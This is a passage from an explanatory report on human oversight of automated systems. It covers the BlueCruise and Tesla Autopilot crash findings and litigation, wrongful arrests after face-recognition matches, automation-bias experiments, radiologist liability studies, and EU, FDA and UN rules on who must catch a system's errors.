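Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that the company stressed that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures, and called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". Alcohol was a key factor for the Ford driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The impaired driver there was in the stationary Honda.

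Ford also said that how automatic braking and speed control functioned was not a factor in either crash. This conflicts with the NTSB's list of contributing factors, unless Ford means only that both features worked as designed. BlueCruise has required drivers to leave automatic braking on since version 1.4. That change would have made no difference in these crashes, because neither driver had switched the braking off. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have occurred with Ford's updated version.

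NHTSA, which can order recalls, said on 31 March 2026 that it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

### Was the driver's failure the cause?

There are good reasons to name the drivers' failures as the probable causes. The San Antonio driver had 12 seconds to see the Honda, and the driver ahead of him avoided it. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding. Liability is also a separate matter, because the NTSB does not assign blame and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

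The NTSB criticises the monitoring system at length but leaves it off both lists of contributing factors, perhaps because a better system might not have prevented either crash. Yet it lists Ford's speed control as a factor in Philadelphia because the design "permitted excessive speed", and it finds that the monitoring system "would have permitted" the driver to use her phone without an alert. By the same reasoning, the monitoring system belongs on that list, at least as a possible factor.

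The word "overreliance" also makes a predictable result of the design sound like a personal failing. The NTSB itself cites decades of research, including the complacency experiments, to argue that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. If a safety system depends on a person doing something people are known to do badly, its designers should plan for that person to fail. The recommendations reflect this, since all six are addressed to Ford or the government rather than drivers.

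The evidence that BlueCruise made these two drivers less attentive is weaker than the NTSB's wording suggests, because people also look at navigation screens and crash while drunk in ordinary cars. The month-long studies with Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot are better evidence that driver assistance changes behaviour, because they followed the same drivers over time.

The case for blaming the driver is stronger in Philadelphia, where she broke the law by drinking and speeding before the car missed anything. The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's screen. He had twice looked away long enough to get an alert, but each time the car let him keep using hands-free mode as soon as he glanced up. In the last five seconds before the crash, it classified him as attentive, although he spent about four of them looking at the screen.

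## Police analysts and face-recognition matches

Detectives who use face recognition often have weeks or months to check its output, whereas a driver has seconds to notice that a car has failed to detect an obstacle. Detectives can also look for evidence unrelated to faces. Police have still arrested innocent people after face-recognition searches, partly because their checks relied on the same resemblance that had produced the false match.

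A face search starts with a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a numerical description of its features. It compares this template with those made from a gallery of photos, such as a state's driving-licence photos, and gives each comparison a similarity score. An analyst then sees a candidate list with the highest scores at the top.

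Police can have the software list only candidates who score above a threshold, in which case the list is sometimes empty, or list a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) points out that a list of fixed length will contain only innocent people if the culprit isn't in the gallery. Analysts may not be able to tell this from the scores. The scores are not probabilities, so calibration in the usual sense does not apply to them, and each algorithm has its own scale.

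### Why a large gallery produces false candidates

The best algorithms are very accurate on good photographs. King cites US government tests in which they reached 99.99% accuracy under ideal conditions, with a gallery of 12 million mugshots. But a search compares one face with many stored images. In 2019, a search of Michigan's database covered about 49 million, whereas a phone compares its user's face with only one.

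In a hypothetical example, police run 100 searches of a gallery that size. The culprit is in the gallery in half of the searches, and the software finds 90% of those culprits.

| Chance that a stranger's photo passes the threshold | False candidates per search | False candidates in 100 searches | Culprits found in 100 searches | Share of candidates who are culprits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 4,900 | 45 | 0.9% |
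| 1 in 100 million | 0.49 | 49 | 45 | 48% |

Even with a false-match rate of one in 100 million, more than half the candidates are innocent. In practice, the stricter threshold needed for that rate would also miss more culprits.

When images are blurred or dark, the scores for true matches fall towards those for strangers, which makes the two harder to tell apart. False-match rates also differ between demographic groups, often by a factor of ten to more than 100 in the government tests. In his own research, King found more false matches among people with darker skin, but could not establish that skin tone alone was the reason. A threshold that produces few false candidates for one group may therefore produce many for another.

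### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. Much of what follows comes from King, whom Williams's lawyers hired, and from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, helped to bring on Williams's behalf. Detroit settled the case without admitting liability.

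The Michigan State Police ran the search for Detroit in March 2019. The probe image showed a man in a baseball cap, badly lit and at an angle. King estimates that the man's eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart. Leading vendors had told King that some of them could handle 35 pixels if the image was otherwise nearly ideal.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank One algorithm, from about 2018 | 243 candidates, with Williams's expired licence photo in ninth place |
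| NEC algorithm, from about 2011, searching the same gallery | 243 candidates, none of them Williams |
| FBI system, searching a separate gallery | No candidates |

Williams's current licence photo was also in the state's gallery, but it appeared on neither list. King argues that this should have made police doubt the match, because a search using an image of Williams himself would probably have found both photos.

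The analyst picked Williams from the 486 candidates. She rated the probe image "poor" and recorded only five of 13 facial features as consistent and unobstructed. Eight photos ranked above his, so she had not simply accepted the software's first choice, and she testified that she didn't use the similarity scores in her comparison. Seeing a list of candidates may still have misled her into assuming that the culprit was among them. A supervisor, who received only the probe image and Williams's photo, approved her choice within four minutes.

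The report to Detroit warned in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification and did not give police probable cause, the reasonable grounds needed for an arrest. The warning had as little effect as the word "Verify" that Skitka's students saw on their screens. According to the complaint, the report left out the similarity score and the other candidates.

A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up with photos of five other people. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but the detective could not get anyone from the store to take part. He instead showed the photos to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the store's video, and she chose Williams. The complaint says that before she chose, police had told her about the face-recognition match and she had compared the photos with a still from the video.

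The detective wrote in the warrant request that face recognition "came back with a hit". According to the complaint, the request left out the fact that the contractor had not witnessed the crime. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video.

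Police could have reached that conclusion earlier without comparing any faces. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. It also says the detective suspected the same thief of robbing other shops, and police had a licence plate from those thefts that was not linked to Williams.

### Why the line-up was not an independent check

A line-up is useful evidence if witnesses are no more likely to choose an innocent suspect than a filler. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, argues that Williams's line-up probably did not meet this condition. The software had picked him out of millions of photos for his resemblance to the thief, while officers had taken the fillers from photos they had saved. Witnesses choose innocent suspects more often when the fillers look less like the culprit. One of Williams's lawyers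 told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that police had in effect used a computer to create "a rigged lineup".

Another invented example shows how much choosing suspects by resemblance weakens the line-up evidence. Police hold line-ups for 100 suspects, 30 of whom are guilty, and witnesses pick 60% of the guilty suspects. They pick 10% of the innocent suspects if those suspects look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, but 40% if software chose them for their resemblance to the culprit.

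| Innocent suspects | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resemblance | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Lookalikes chosen by software | 18 | 28 | 39% |

Witnesses and face-recognition algorithms tend to confuse the same faces, much as mammogram readers and their software tend to miss the same cancers. With lookalikes, a witness picking the suspect therefore raises the chance of guilt only from 30% to 39%. A detective who treats the witness as independent of the algorithm will greatly overestimate the strength of the case.

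Resemblance may have mattered less in Williams's line-up than Kovera suggests, because the detective used the current licence photo, which neither algorithm had ranked among its 243 closest matches. A bigger problem was that the contractor had no memory of the thief, so she was repeating the analyst's comparison, using the same poor video, after hearing what the answer was supposed to be.

Porcha Woodruff's case shows how a lookalike found by a face search can mislead a witness. In 2023, Detroit police investigating a carjacking ran a search that returned 73 candidates, and the victim picked Woodruff from a line-up. She was heavily pregnant, but the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) says that the detective realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. Detroit's police chief later acknowledged that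 going straight from a face search to a line-up could "taint" the line-up.

### Other wrongful arrests

Detroit police had made a similar mistake with Michael Oliver in July 2019. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, they jailed him for more than two days over a phone theft, after searching with a distorted still that did not clearly show the thief's face. The ACLU says the warrant requests for Williams, Oliver and Woodruff each relied solely on a false match and a witness's choice from six photos.

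Cases have continued in other states. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (June 2026) reports a suit by a Florida man against several police agencies.

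CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology. A *Washington Post* investigation cited by the ACLU found this failure to disclose in records from 15 states. Calculating an error rate would require a complete count of wrongful arrests and also the number of arrests that followed a correct match.

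In August 2025, a judge dismissed Woodruff's suit against the detective. According to Michigan Public, the judge found her arrest troubling but said her lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

In November 2026, a different judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who had allegedly relied on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". In Woodruff's case, by contrast, a victim had picked her out of a line-up. A line-up may therefore make an arrest much easier to defend even when it adds little real evidence.

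### How well people judge the software's suggestions

Trained examiners are supposed to remove false candidates before a detective sees them. The ACLU cites research by the psychologist David White and colleagues, who found that people made mistakes about half the time when deciding which faces on a candidate list matched the probe image. That error rate doesn't show how much the list influenced them, since strangers' faces are hard to match even without software. Researchers could measure that influence by giving examiners the same faces in a different order or with altered scores.

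Experiments on military decisions come closer to isolating the effect of advice. Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with the public. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side, and then they received advice. On the easier images, which participants could check against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer from an AI in 9.0% of trials and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

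Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The public scored only 52% in the practice rounds, compared with 77% for the cadets. A score of 52% is about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should account for some of this difference in skill, but five practice images give only a rough measure of it.

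Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because, if the advice was right in about half the trials, as the random design implies, the 45% figure would mean that people rejected almost all the correct advice they received. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

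Knowing more about AI may help, but the relationship is not simple. In an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it too much, while greater knowledge makes their reliance more appropriate. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. But when Kahn and colleagues analysed the two groups together, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. They tested for a steady trend, so they could have missed a tendency to follow wrong advice that first rises and then falls as knowledge increases.

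The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the label carried no information, though Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-placed trust. A high similarity score could likewise sway a police analyst who doesn't know how often photos of two different people score that high.

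### The case for face searches and Detroit's new rules

Nobody could look through 49 million photos by hand. Even King, testifying for Williams, calls face recognition a very powerful tool for generating leads. If a list of 243 candidates includes the culprit, the search has narrowed the field by a factor of about 200,000, and the other 242 people come to no harm if detectives rule them out with other evidence. Detroit's former police chief James Craig estimated that the software would misidentify someone 96% of the time if police used it alone, but even one good lead in 25 could be valuable in a murder case.

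Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 but kept the technology. The city paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The agreement also commits the police to new rules that address most of the failures in his case (attached to U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice*).

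| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| The analyst used a poor image | Examiners must reject unsuitable images |
| Only his expired photo matched | The report must give the dates of the person's other photos in the database |
| A supervisor approved the match in four minutes | A second examiner and a supervisor must both sign off |
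| The match led straight to a line-up | Police need independent evidence before holding a line-up |
| The contractor had not seen the thief and knew of the match | Only eyewitnesses may take part, and police must not tell them about the search |
| The detective stood nearby during the line-up | An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must run it |
| Police arrested him on the match and the line-up | An arrest needs further independent evidence |

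The police also agreed to audit arrests that followed face searches from 2017 to 2023, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The requirements for independent evidence are the most important, because the other line-up rules cannot remove the suspect's resemblance to the culprit. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't give it away, but the witness will still see a lookalike. Drawing the fillers from the same candidate list could make the line-up fairer, but Detroit's rules discourage this because a witness might then be unable to tell a guilty suspect from the fillers.

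A second examiner's review may offer less protection than it seems to. Under the rules, the second examiner is supposed to corroborate a lead, which suggests that they know whom the first examiner chose. An examiner who saw the whole list without knowing that choice would be a better check, especially if "none of these" were a normal answer.

The detective making the arrest also has to follow the rules. According to the complaint, Detroit had stopped using face recognition for non-violent thefts more than three months before it arrested Williams, but did not apply its new policies to old searches. Florence's policy also treated a match as only a lead, according to Osorio's suit. Detroit now requires two commanding officers to approve in writing any arrest that follows a face search, so a detective can no longer skip the rules unnoticed.

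### Which errors lead to a wrongful arrest

The most hazardous output is a false candidate who looks enough like the culprit to convince the examiner, the detective and an honest witness. Returning such a candidate may not be a software error. King says that the police had configured the software to find faces with some similarity to the thief's, and that it did so. If Williams's old photo did resemble the probe image, the output correctly indicated similarity, and the mistake was to treat similarity as identity. The heart-monitor users made the same kind of mistake when they took a normal rhythm to mean a healthy heart.

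If the software fails to find the culprit, the crime can go unsolved. If it fills the candidate list anyway, it also endangers innocent people, because every candidate is false and the examiner has no true match to compare them with. An empty list is safer for innocent people because it gives the detective no one to arrest, whereas clinicians in Jabbour's experiment missed diseases when the model withheld its prediction. In the Williams case, the FBI's system returned no candidates, and King argues that this should have made the analysts more suspicious of the other two lists.

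## Who is held responsible when the operator and the system disagree

The people who sued over wrongful arrests blamed detectives and police agencies for accepting a wrong match. Patients can also sue a doctor for rejecting a correct output. If juries punish doctors more harshly for that than for accepting a wrong output, doctors have a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

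Few precedents exist for how AI affects malpractice cases, so Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues ran an experiment with mock jurors. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two hypothetical lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether the jurors learned how often it was wrong.

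| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a known share of its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that jurors in the lung-cancer case sided with the patient 78.7% of the time when the AI had flagged the cancer, more often than when the AI had missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version.

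Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, which would explain why hearing the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient. For a radiologist who overruled a flag, the relevant figure is the share of flags that are false. Dismissing a flag looks much more reasonable to a juror who knows that 95 out of 100 are false than to one who knows only that this flag was correct. But that figure is an average over all flags, and the AI's many false flags on harmless calcifications don't make it easier to excuse dismissing a flag on an obvious bleed.

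Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that in a second experiment, 282 people read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's flag already showing, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

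Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer may also be safer for patients, just as it was safer for physicians in the dermatology experiments to judge first. But it takes more time, and radiologists have little to spare. Hospitals might also adopt the second reading mainly as a legal precaution, and radiologists might hurry through it.

These percentages may not apply in a courtroom, because the participants only read a short description, while real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers value settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can also affect doctors whose cases never go to trial.

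### How a harmless false alarm becomes a needless test

When a system wrongly flags a healthy scan, it does little harm if the radiologist looks at the spot, recognises a calcification and moves on. Legal risk can make the radiologist less willing to dismiss the flag. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they turn out to be wrong, "this will be used against you".

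Suppose an AI tool flags 1,000 scans on which a radiologist sees no bleed. A follow-up scan costs $400, and missing a bleed does the patient $60,000 worth of harm. For the patient, a follow-up is worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above 400 ÷ 60,000, or 0.67%. The radiologist correctly puts the chance at 2% for 50 of the scans, 0.2% for 250 and 0.05% for the other 700, and therefore orders 50 follow-ups.

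Suppose that losing a lawsuit would cost the radiologist $500,000 in money and reputation. If one in five missed bleeds leads to a trial, and jurors side with the patient 56% of the time, each missed bleed has an expected legal cost of 0.2 × 0.56 × $500,000 = $56,000. An AI flag on file might make a trial and a defeat more likely. If three in five missed bleeds led to a trial, and jurors sided with the patient 73% of the time, the expected cost would be $219,000.

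| What the radiologist takes into account | Cost of a missed bleed | Orders a follow-up if the chance of a bleed is above | Follow-ups per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient | $60,000 | 0.67% | 50 |
| Harm and ordinary legal risk | $116,000 | 0.34% | 50 |
| Harm and legal risk with a flag on file | $279,000 | 0.14% | 300 |

The 250 extra scans would cost $100,000 and find half a bleed on average, which would prevent $30,000 of harm. The AI is still as accurate as before, but the radiologist is acting on more of its false alarms, which raises the middle factor in the formula for harm.

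Most of this effect depends on assuming that a flag makes a lawsuit more likely. The jurors' harsher verdicts alone would lower the threshold only from 0.34% to 0.30%, and the radiologist would order no extra scans. The assumption is plausible because, according to the review *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. A patient's lawyer could then find a flag that the radiologist had dismissed.

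*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with an AI tool that flags bleeds. About 32% said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, and one respondent wrote that it could "frame" them. 31% said its frequent false alarms made them second-guess themselves. Only two of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression.

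So a radiologist may order a test because of an AI flag they don't believe. This isn't automation bias, and a course on automation bias wouldn't help, because the radiologist already suspects that the AI is wrong. The survey shows that the motive exists but not how often the radiologists act on it, because it did not measure how many tests they ordered.

Some legal pressure could also help. The clinical officers in Kenya ignored a lot of sound advice, and radiologists who rarely trust a flag they disagree with may be dismissing some real bleeds. In the example, the radiologist estimated every chance correctly, but if the true chance of a bleed in the middle group were 1% instead of 0.2%, the 250 extra scans would find two or three bleeds and be well worth the money.

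### When following unusual advice is as safe as refusing it

An AI system that recommends a treatment creates a different legal problem, because its advice may conflict with standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this problem with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases in Germany.

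Participants all read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by a chemotherapy dose. In different versions of the story, an AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
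|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest ratings in all three groups, unsurprisingly, since they went against both the AI and normal practice. More worryingly, the last two rows show that when the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who gave it got about the same ratings as doctors who kept to standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, also found that accepting an AI's advice reduced judgments of liability.

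Tacconelli and colleagues see this as good news for precision medicine, in which doctors tailor treatment to the patient, because fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from following a good but unusual recommendation. The finding is a problem when the recommendation is wrong, because these ratings suggest that a doctor who rejects the AI's unusual dose and gives standard care gains little extra protection in court.

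In these experiments, participants penalised people for rejecting advice that was correct or conventional, but penalised them little or not at all for accepting unconventional advice. The results do not show that jurors always favour whoever obeys the AI. All the ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

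The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what happens when a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the early blame. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor partly because the display was misleading.

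Tom Lawton, an intensive-care doctor, and his colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians who use AI could become "liability sinks". When an AI system recommends a treatment, the clinician makes the final decision and so is legally answerable for it. But the clinician usually can't see how the system arrived at its recommendation, and may have time only to check that it looks sensible. If suing the developer is harder than suing the clinician, the clinician ends up paying damages for errors that only the developer could have fixed.

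The public also seems to place more responsibility on the operator. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because people see the operator as controlling how the technology is used. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

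There is a good case for holding operators responsible when they have real control, because they can see the particular patient or road, which the developer never does, and they choose whether to use the system. Accountability may also make people more careful, as Mosier's experiment with pilots suggested. A doctor who faced no consequences for errors might approve the system's output without checking it.

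Both sides can agree that control matters and still disagree about how much of it an operator has in practice. An operator needs enough time and evidence to spot an error, as well as the final say. By that standard, a radiologist who can spend another minute on a scan has more control than a clinician who has ten seconds to respond, even though both have the same authority to reject the system's output.

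Both the operator and the manufacturer can be held responsible. The NTSB named the drivers' failures as the probable causes of the two BlueCruise crashes, but it addressed its recommendations to Ford and the government. A civil jury can go further and assign each party a percentage of the fault, as one did in Miami in 2025.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides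 Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about any of them or apply its emergency brakes. A driver-assistance system can therefore detect hazards correctly and still fail its driver by neither warning them nor braking.

McGee's own statements strongly supported holding him responsible. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and he later accepted that it was his job, not the car's, to react to the stop sign. If he had been watching the road, he could have clearly seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

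McGee also said he had thought the car would stop for a parked car. Victor and colleagues found the same expectation mismatch on the Swedish test track, and drivers can have it even when they understand the rules correctly. McGee knew that he was responsible but apparently expected the car to protect him if he made a mistake.

Tesla's own records showed that the driver, McGee, was not paying attention. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts", the lockouts that Autopilot imposes on drivers who ignore its warnings. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla instructed drivers in the manual to use Autopilot's steering only on motorways and similar roads, but let them switch it on elsewhere.

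Autopilot's part in causing the crash is harder to establish. An expert for the victims' side conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe without Autopilot, as other drivers have run the same stop sign. As with the test-track experiments, there is no baseline for comparison.

Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that Tesla had never faced a significant finding of liability over Autopilot in court. In August 2025, the jury found the company 33% responsible. It assigned the other 67% to McGee, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026).

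| What Tesla has to pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

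### What the victims' side wanted Tesla to build

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, gives the fullest argument for leaving responsibility with the driver. It lists three features that the victims' side said the car should have had: software to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

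The Chamber argues that none of these was standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that a system that brakes for more hazards would also brake more often when there is no hazard. Ford gave a similar reason for limiting BlueCruise's response to stationary objects. The Chamber warns that if manufacturers must pay whenever a reckless driver misuses a new safety feature, they will stop offering such features.

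The trade-off over braking is real, but the Chamber's statement that McGee overrode every safety feature goes further than the court's order, which records that Autopilot was still partly engaged and that the two sides disputed whether emergency braking was active. The argument about industry custom is also weaker for Tesla because it had 23 strikeouts on file for McGee. Tesla could have locked him out for longer with existing technology.

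The division of fault affects what a manufacturer has reason to fix. Suppose a better monitoring system would cost $100 million and prevent crashes that do $150 million of harm. It is worth installing, but a company that pays for only 33% of the harm would save about $50 million and lose money by installing it. Punitive damages can make the company pay for the rest of the harm, but they can also make it pay too much. The Chamber is concerned about this because one unpredictable award may exceed the harm that a whole fleet of cars does in a year.

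Other cases may not resolve the question soon, because Tesla has been settling them. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver. Before the settlement, the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. This approach treats the manufacturer's advertising as part of the problem, which makes sense if crashes depend on what drivers expect the car to do.

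### When the driver overrides the car

The NTSB has since settled the dispute over the June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The agency found that the driver had overridden the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Both drivers overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, but McGee still relied on it for everything except speed. He pressed the pedal by no more than 20%, and the car continued to steer while he looked for his phone. In the Texas crash, the driver's own command made the car accelerate, and the crash could have happened without any error by the system.

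The finding that the driver overrode Full Self-Driving strengthens the case for holding him responsible for the Texas crash, but it does not explain why he pressed the accelerator. If he mistook it for the brake, for example, a designer might still ask whether a car on a residential street should obey a fully pressed accelerator. NHTSA is also investigating (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

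### How European, American and UN rules divide the work

Regulators also decide before any accident how much to expect of operators. The table compares Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, with the FDA's guidance on software that advises clinicians and UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance.

| Rule | What it expects of the operator | What it expects of the developer |
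|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override the output when necessary | Design the system so that people can do this |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software | Make that basis clear, or have the FDA regulate the software as a medical device |
| UN Regulation 171 | Watch the road and stay ready to take over at any time | Monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate warnings, and avoid misleading drivers about what the system can do |

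Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. For face recognition and similar systems, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

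The AI Act does not cover who pays after an accident. A separate EU directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving negligence. It covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. This could weaken the liability-sink argument in Europe by making it easier for patients to claim compensation from the developer.

The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, interprets a law that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the agency regulates brain-bleed detectors as devices. Software that offers treatment advice from a patient's notes may qualify if the clinician can independently review the reasons for the advice. The revised guidance is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is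 clinically appropriate.

This test measures whether clinicians can check the advice, not whether they do. The Pakistani physicians could check ChatGPT's advice, but those who received flawed advice still did much worse. A developer can meet the requirement by displaying reasons, but displayed reasons only made wrong advice more persuasive to the students in Wuhan.

The UN regulation, in force since September 2024, comes closest to providing for a driver who fails to supervise, because it requires the car to respond when the driver stops paying attention. The regulation does not bind the United States, where the crashes in Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania took place. All three rules, like EASA's lower levels for aviation, rely on a person to catch the system's errors.

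All of these rules would be stronger if they required evidence from tests with planted errors. A developer could show a regulator what share of the wrong outputs trained operators caught under realistic time pressure. If they caught half, neither the rules nor a court should treat the operator as a reliable safeguard.

### The American Medical Association's proposed shield

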